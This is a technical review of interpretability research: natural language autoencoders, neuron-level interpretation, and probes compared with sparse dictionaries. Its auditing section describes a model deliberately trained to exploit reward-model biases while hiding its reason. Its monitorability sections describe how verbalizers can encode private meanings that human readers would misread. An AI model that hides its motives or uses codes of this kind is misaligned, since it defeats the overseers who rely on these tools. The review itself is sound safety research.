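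This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be tracking at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the guesses. In later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's text close to this style. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

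The warm start typically explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65%, but the models, layers and activation scaling differ too much to rank the two methods.

### What free text can express

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of its latents, which have to be labelled first. A natural language autoencoder describes the activation in English, so it has no labelling stage and no fixed list of concepts.

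Free-text descriptions can also capture combinations of activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with word analogies on four open models. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description of the result mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, 80–87% of descriptions contained the target word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. The success rate was 77–82% for analogies where the last added word alone never produced the target. The verbalizers had trained only on single activations, not on combinations.

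There is evidence that verbalizers do more than guess the surrounding text and paraphrase it. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took verbalizers trained only on the original models and tested them on versions fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever using it. On identical text that didn't contain the word, the verbalizers named the right model's secret at 12–25% of positions and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

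### Results on Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They used five tasks with known answers to test what a reader could infer from the descriptions, and scores improved during training for all three models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on text classification. The Opus descriptions explained less variance than the Haiku ones but did best on four of the five tasks, so variance explained is a poor way to compare different models. The tasks are useful for tracking training, but they don't show that the method reveals anything new, because a reader with the original text would probably do well on all five.

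Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (models that score a language model's answers during training). They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

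One of the other tools was a sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of generic text. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents found none for reward-model bias itself. Free-text descriptions should avoid this kind of coverage failure.

Several details make the result less impressive. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its descriptions may have drawn partly on knowledge of the invented study already in its weights. The researchers had also revised an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included those about the study, search alone worked well and the descriptions didn't help. But when agents could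 search all the training data, the descriptions raised the success rate.

Descriptions have also helped researchers find real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

### False claims

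The descriptions contain many false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean history, one description mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

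Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, got a worse result when they repeated the training on three open models. False or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models:

| Target model | Text classified correctly from the description | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
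|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 76% |

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, so the last column overstates the errors. Even so, a description can be useful as a whole when most of its claims are unreliable.

The reconstruction score does little to discourage this. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in the Qwen descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This test misses some claims that matter, so 2% is a lower bound. But reconstruction also changed little under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depends mainly on the gist.

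The guesses used for the warm start can greatly affect how plausible a system's claims are while barely changing how much variance it explains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that used deliberately implausible guesses. The resulting system explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%.

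### Private codes

The two models could also agree on a code that a human reader would misread. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ a rule that replaces every possible text with a different one, such that each original can be recovered. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, then

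$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V.$$

The reconstructions are exactly the same as before, but "copyright" might now stand for "trademark", and a reader would have no way to tell.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the Claude descriptions. Paraphrasing them, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. But these changes preserve the meaning, so they would also preserve a code made of false claims. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial systems, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored that wording but still used the true claims.

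Denamganaï did a similar check on released systems by giving each model's reconstructor the other model's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor performed as well on the Qwen descriptions as Qwen's own did. But the Gemma descriptions seem to contain some private conventions, since Gemma's reconstructor performed better on them than Qwen's did.

### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even without codes, a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. Their example is a description that lists apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the part about bad news, or replacing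 it with a false account of the activation's purpose, need not change the score.

They contrast this with an experiment that could have shown the explanation it tested to be wrong. Researchers suspected that Claude Haiku 3.5 finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas. When they replaced that internal feature with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

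A possible reply is that editing a description can also change what a model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words pick out something the model uses, but point out that the evidence for this comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

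Their objection is right about the score, but it doesn't show that the explanations are usually wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. But some descriptions are hard to confirm. For example, descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld note that an activation that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would behave in the same way.

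Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying and explaining. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account of one aspect and up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model then had to pick the true account using only the description of one activation from near the end of the conversation. Scores were scaled so that 0% was its result with an unrelated description and 100% was a perfect result. It scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Telling which conversation an account came from was much easier.

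Part of this loss may occur before the verbalizer runs, because one activation need not contain every detail of a conversation. A linear probe on the activation also closed no more than about 30% of the gap. Denamganaï avoided this problem in a second experiment, which gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint and tested whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

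### The cost of a description

A dictionary only has to be labelled once, and reading a new activation then takes almost no computation. A natural language autoencoder has to write a new text for every activation. For the Claude models, each text is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a million-token collection would mean generating 500 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

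Auditors can save money by choosing which tokens to describe. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions of tokens in transcripts that contained prompt injections (instructions planted in a model's input), lies or concealed words. They trained a simple model to predict, from the structure of the chat alone, which tokens would have relevant descriptions. On three of the four datasets, describing the 5% of tokens that this model ranked highest found the threat about 96% as often as describing all of them. The simple model learned from transcripts with the same kinds of threat, so it may work less well on unanticipated threats.

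### Longer training and new recipes

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested on Qwen3-8B whether more training helps auditors, as it should if reconstruction rewards what they need. Some of their tasks concern things the model seems to pick up but can't report well, such as a writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of these questions, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

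Performance on all the tasks improved sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but performance declined on two tasks: identifying a book's period and revealing how the model solved maths problems. Recovery of secret words kept improving for most of the training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces details that have little effect on reconstruction with details that help it more.

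They also built an improved verbalizer that receives activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier positions. For the last 50 training rounds, another language model checks the description against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate and did little harm to performance on other tasks, except for detecting concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. Checking throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague. For an announcement from Cornell's Korean programme, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one checked throughout training described a "likely university setting".

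The checker can't verify claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewards nor penalises them. Statements about the text can therefore become more accurate without those claims improving.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of all the unit-length activations that fit a description, the lowest possible expected error is

$$2-2\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2.$$

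Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still zero. The error is therefore 2, the same as with no description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for this information. Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it uses the description to denoise. If the noisy copy points north-east, "east or west" helps by ruling out north. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards descriptions for helping to predict activations, whether or not they are true.

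### Does free text solve the coverage problem?

Free text removes part of the problem because a verbalizer can name anything the target model has a word for, including a London borough that has no latent of its own in a dictionary. The auditing test suggests that this matters in practice.

But a verbalizer that can name a concept may not do so when the concept is present. A description has limited space, and training favors whatever helps reconstruction most. The missing hints in Denamganaï's experiment are gaps in coverage too, even though the verbalizer had the words for them.

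Descriptions are likely to get wrong the concepts that dictionaries lack. These rare concepts are often specific people, places and works, and verbalizers hallucinate most about specific details. A description might name Hackney when the text is about Camden and still reconstruct the activation well. Natural language autoencoders therefore mostly replace the problem of missing concepts with the problem of inaccurate descriptions.

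This makes the problem harder to manage in one respect, because every description contains new claims that need checking, whereas researchers can test a latent's label once and apply the result wherever the latent is active. A fair comparison, which none of these studies made, would involve running both methods on text about each of the 32 boroughs and counting how often a description names the right borough, a wrong one or none.

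## Interpreting neurons directly

Nobody knows how many latents a complete dictionary would need, but a network's designers set the number of neurons before training. Choi and colleagues labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B for about \$21,000. At the same price per label, a billion latents would cost \$46 million for a single layer. Catalogues for other models are growing too, and Neuronpedia now offers 8.6 million neurons from nine models, according to its *The Residual Stream* (2026).

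A complete catalogue helps only if single neurons mean something. In most current language models, neuron $i$ multiplies two numbers:

$$a_i=\sigma(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input to the feed-forward part of the layer, $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ are learned directions, and $\sigma$ is a smoothed version of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, so the neuron is off when that factor is near zero. Otherwise the neuron adds $a_i\mathbf{w}_i$ to the residual stream, where the direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the same for every token. Since $a_i$ can be positive or negative, researchers often treat the two signs as separate units, called *poles*.

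### Why researchers moved to latents

The early evidence was discouraging. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and only 0.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL had a label that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the GPT-2 XL labelling project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that only about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable even by the project's most generous measure.

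Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3. Randomly chosen latents also scored higher on automated interpretability than randomly chosen neurons. The low correlations show that most latents aren't copies of neurons, but a neuron that matches no latent could still have a clear meaning.

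The 82% figure also gives every latent the same weight, however often it is active. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) also counted activations. They studied 13 public transcoders, which imitate the feed-forward part of a layer, and called a latent neuron-like if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, 37% of the latents were neuron-like, and they accounted for 83% of all activations. For the 1B model, the figures were 6% and 58%. Neuron-like latents were much rarer in early layers, and they are probably rarer in dictionaries for the residual stream, where the contributions of many layers mix.

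Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with two random seeds for each size:

| Latents | Latents that reappear under the other seed | Of these, neuron-like |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

A million latents produced about as many reproducible units as the layer has neuron poles (20,480). Only half of those units were copies of neurons, so the similar totals are partly a coincidence. Requiring a latent to reappear under another seed may also be too strict a test, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents often describe a subspace that different runs share. Longer training might also make more latents reproducible, since in a transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder directions of the other latents still had a median similarity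 of 0.48 to their random starting values.

### Circuits made of neurons

A *circuit* is a small set of a model's units that accounts for a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuits with which Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or plural verb, for example after "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". Their measure $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they ran the model with every unit outside it held at its average activation:

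$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with all units held at their averages. *Completeness* uses the same formula but holds the circuit's own units at their averages and leaves the rest alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying the change in its activation between the singular and plural sentences by the gradient of $m$ in a linearised copy of the model. The 200 or so most influential neurons, with a neuron counted separately at each token, were nearly perfect on both measures. Circuits of autoencoder latents were no smaller. Earlier studies had used a poor baseline, the entries of the feed-forward part's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Circuits built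 from those entries had to be about 100 times as large.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the strength of one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These neurons clearly do something a person can describe, but because the researchers selected them by hand, it is unclear how many of the other 234 do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

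### Goodfire's measurements

The largest claims for neurons come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so benefits if models look easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

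*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Agents experimented on the model's neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

| Test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero | Loss rises by 2.9% | The unaltered model |
| Judge from the description whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% correct | Random text as the negative examples |
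| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description | Repairs 73% of the restorable damage | 0% is the neuron switched off, 100% the most that the test could restore |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger than any recorded activation | The maximum in 10 billion tokens |

The 95% figure has the same weakness as detection scores for latents, because random text rarely contains anything close to what the neuron responds to. The 73% figure is more informative, because it depends on predicting activations token by token well enough for the model to use them. However, it covers only strong activations and isn't comparable with the simulation scores of Choi and colleagues, which are correlations.

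The first result also needs a qualification. Each token in this model passes through a few chosen experts and one *shared expert*, which is always on. inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert untouched. Including the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. If they had ranked all the neurons together, they could have kept only 12% for the same rise in loss.

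The pseudonymous inneratom-ai then repeated the test on 23 open models. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite. A model has a finite number of neurons to catalogue, but the number needed to account for one token grows with the model. In Gemma 3 27B, it is about 4,600 in each of the 62 layers.

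Far fewer neurons may be enough if a researcher corrects their output. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's strongest neurons and trained a linear map to correct their output. The model's predictions then changed less than when a transcoder replaced the layer, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to improve reconstruction without much effect on the model's predictions.

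### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Goodfire's measurements accompany Cammarata's essay, which argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Some of this evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture. With later improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

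If networks combine unrelated concepts in single neurons when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have messier neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found coarser concepts in the smaller ones. A small model might have one neuron for cars where a large one has several for particular kinds of car. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually acquires related uses during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think these uses were unrelated.

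Other researchers doubt that this changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article in which Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update for the field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

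The essay's evidence also concerns neurons, and superposition is a broader idea. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if the features are perpendicular but don't line up with individual neurons. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove superposition. Clean neurons don't refute it either. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension, so their directions have to overlap there even if every neuron has a single clear role.

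*Complete or Sparse* (2026) suggests that both sides could be right about different networks. It proves that when concepts are sparse and activations can't be negative, the best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons. If there are too few, the best code spreads concepts across them. Which case applies to a language model depends on how many concepts the model has, which nobody has measured.

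### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about nine in ten poles mainly do one job, though many also have minor related uses. Around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included, how deep the neuron is in the network, and what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three.

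The cut-off affects how neurons compare with transcoder latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a unit's activating texts can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but clearly worse on samples from the whole range of activation strengths. Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations by showing that these, mainly the ones above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, have most of the influence on later layers. This is a good reason to study them first, but a label based on them won't predict everything that activates the neuron.

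Neurons look simpler when judged by their output than by their inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

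Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into *modes* by which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They find that most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. Grouping activations this way is less subjective than deciding whether two texts are about the same thing, although someone still has to choose how finely to divide the modes. In *NeuronScope*, by contrast, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) regard polysemanticity as widespread and a fundamental obstacle to interpreting neurons one at a time.

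The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and proposes testing its methods on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. inneratom-ai found that neurons in the experts of two other mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens between experts. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

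### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Describing every neuron in a model would still not describe every concept it represents. Llama 3.1 8B has 917,504 poles, counting the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. If it represented a billion concepts, at most 0.09% of them could each have their own pole, and the rest would have to be represented by combinations of poles.

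Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with 1,500 two-word phrases is the nearest equivalent to the London borough test. For each phrase, they picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether each one's strongest activation was on that phrase. This was true for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. Yet the chosen neurons separated text containing the phrase from other text almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. A neuron can evidently detect a phrase well even when it activates most strongly on something else. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, 20.1% of the phrases had a matching neuron.

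The same study found no dedicated neuron for "red" when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for it. Three neurons, each with several meanings, were active together, and the transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons to represent "red" cleanly. Dictionaries still have a clear advantage over neurons for specific concepts like this one.

Facts are spread more widely. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

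Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is an open question, according to *Media Monitor*. Labelling combinations in advance would be cheaper for neurons than for the features of a large dictionary, but still expensive. The neuron poles of Llama 3.1 8B form about 420 billion pairs, which would cost \$84 million to label at the one-shot price. Most facts probably involve far more than two neurons.

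## What a partial set of labelled latents can support

A dictionary that lacks latents for many concepts and has many inaccurate labels can still be useful, depending on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. One good latent can be enough to show that a model represents something. To show that a model is not doing something, such as planning to deceive its user, a researcher needs a dictionary that covers the relevant concepts, labels that identify their latents, and latents that activate reliably.

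### What one good latent can show

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" is active while a model answers a question. The label may be wrong, but a researcher has time to check a single label thoroughly, with new texts and difficult counterexamples. They can then change the latent's strength and see whether the answer changes. The result doesn't depend on how many other concepts the dictionary lacks.

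The edit should leave the rest of the activation alone. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error, which could change the answer by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a version that avoids this problem. If the latent has direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the researcher changes its strength from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(z_i'-z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

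If editing a direction changes the model's answer, the direction can affect the output, but the model may not have been using it before the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that is normally inactive. Switching off a latent that is already active is therefore better evidence that the model uses it than amplifying one far beyond its normal strength. Even this test can miss a latent the model uses, because the model may reach the same answer by another route.

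### What an unsuccessful search can show

Now suppose the researcher searches the labels for "deception" and finds nothing active. About 60% of London boroughs had a latent in the 34M Claude dictionary, and 62% of the one-shot labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked were adequate. If the two chances are independent, the chance that someone can find a concept by its label is

$$0.60\times0.62\approx37\%.$$

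This is only an illustration. The two figures come from different language models and dictionaries of very different sizes, and coverage of boroughs may be a poor guide to coverage of deception. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because common concepts are probably more likely to have both a latent and a good label. The result could be between 22% and 60%, depending on how the two overlap. The calculation also counts some bad labels twice, since Templeton and colleagues had to read labels to decide whether a borough had a latent.

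The latent must also activate when the concept is present. With the average sensitivity of about 0.86 that Tian and colleagues measured in million-latent dictionaries, 37% falls to 32%. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent for mentions of living rooms that was nearly perfect at detecting the phrase in English but did not activate on its French translation. It also describes a latent that identified Italian concepts almost perfectly but had a label about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so searching the labels for "Italy" would not have found it.

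A search that misses most concepts should barely change an auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is doing something dangerous, and that the search would reveal it 37% of the time, with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.10\times0.63}{0.10\times0.63+0.90}\approx6.5\%.$$

If the search would reveal the behaviour 99% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

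Most behaviours involve more than one concept, so an auditor may be able to detect a behaviour without finding every concept involved. If deception involved five concepts and an auditor had an independent 37% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one would be 90%. But the gaps are unlikely to be independent, because a dictionary trained on text with little deception in it could lack all five.

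Some researchers hoped that dictionaries would eventually be complete enough to rule out dangers. In a 2025 forum discussion, Sam Marks of Anthropic calls this plan "enumerative safety" and says it requires exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability. Marks, who never relied on the plan, thinks those who did have good reason to be disappointed. Marks expects vague and approximate interpretability to be useful already if interpretability is ever going to be useful.

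### Detecting a known concept

An auditor who has examples of a concept can look for latents that activate on them instead of relying on labels. But the same examples can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations directly. A probe needs no dictionary, so it is a natural baseline for judging whether the dictionary adds anything.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison for harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests or pressure the model to comply, and harmless tasks about harmful text, such as counting its words. The jailbreaks and harmless tasks differed between the two sets. They expected a classifier based on a few latents to handle this change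 well, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. Classifiers that used one latent could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

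Marks objects that this is a poor test of dictionaries. Even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not work better on new data than an ordinary probe. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why linear probes trained on the full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, also did significantly worse on the new prompts. The reconstruction had evidently lost information about harmful intent. This could be because the dictionary failed to learn the concept, or because the model has no single feature for it and the probe combines many.

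Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They cited the probing results, which alone would not have persuaded them, along with other teams' negative results, known problems such as absorption and low sensitivity, and the shortage of convincing successes. They still saw some use for autoencoders. Their dictionaries had helped them notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

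Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B. They tested whether adding classifiers built on latents to a set of five standard methods improved performance. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of data, they chose a latent-based classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

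They then made the tasks harder in ways they thought might favour latents. They used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or gave some examples the wrong answer. Adding latents did not improve average performance in any of these settings. When they changed the language or style of the test data, latent-based classifiers did worse than ordinary probes. Increasing the dictionary size from 16,000 to a million latents made little difference, which suggests that larger dictionaries alone would not have closed the gap.

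Kantamneni and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of classifiers built on latents shrank when they improved the competing methods. Classifiers that used only the last token's latents beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. Using each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the standard methods were still using only the last token. When the researchers added a probe to the standard methods that learns which tokens to draw on, the figure fell to 8.7%.

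### Steering toward a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and *steering*, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models from Neuronpedia's labels for existing latents. Every concept therefore had a latent that was supposed to represent it, so missing latents could not explain a poor result.

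A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score for ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$ is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. For example, a model steered towards alcohol answered a question about how to say "good evening" in French with "Bonsoir" and a warning about excessive drinking. It received 2 for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 1.5.

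The table shows averages over the four layers. The detection score is the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent that the label belongs to | 0.695 | 0.165 |
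| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Inaccurate labels make latents worse at detecting concepts when the latents are chosen by label. Using 144 labelled examples to choose the latent instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries usually contained a latent that detected the concept well, but it often wasn't the one with the matching label. Even the higher score was only about the same as the score from counting words (0.914), and choosing a better detector did not improve steering.

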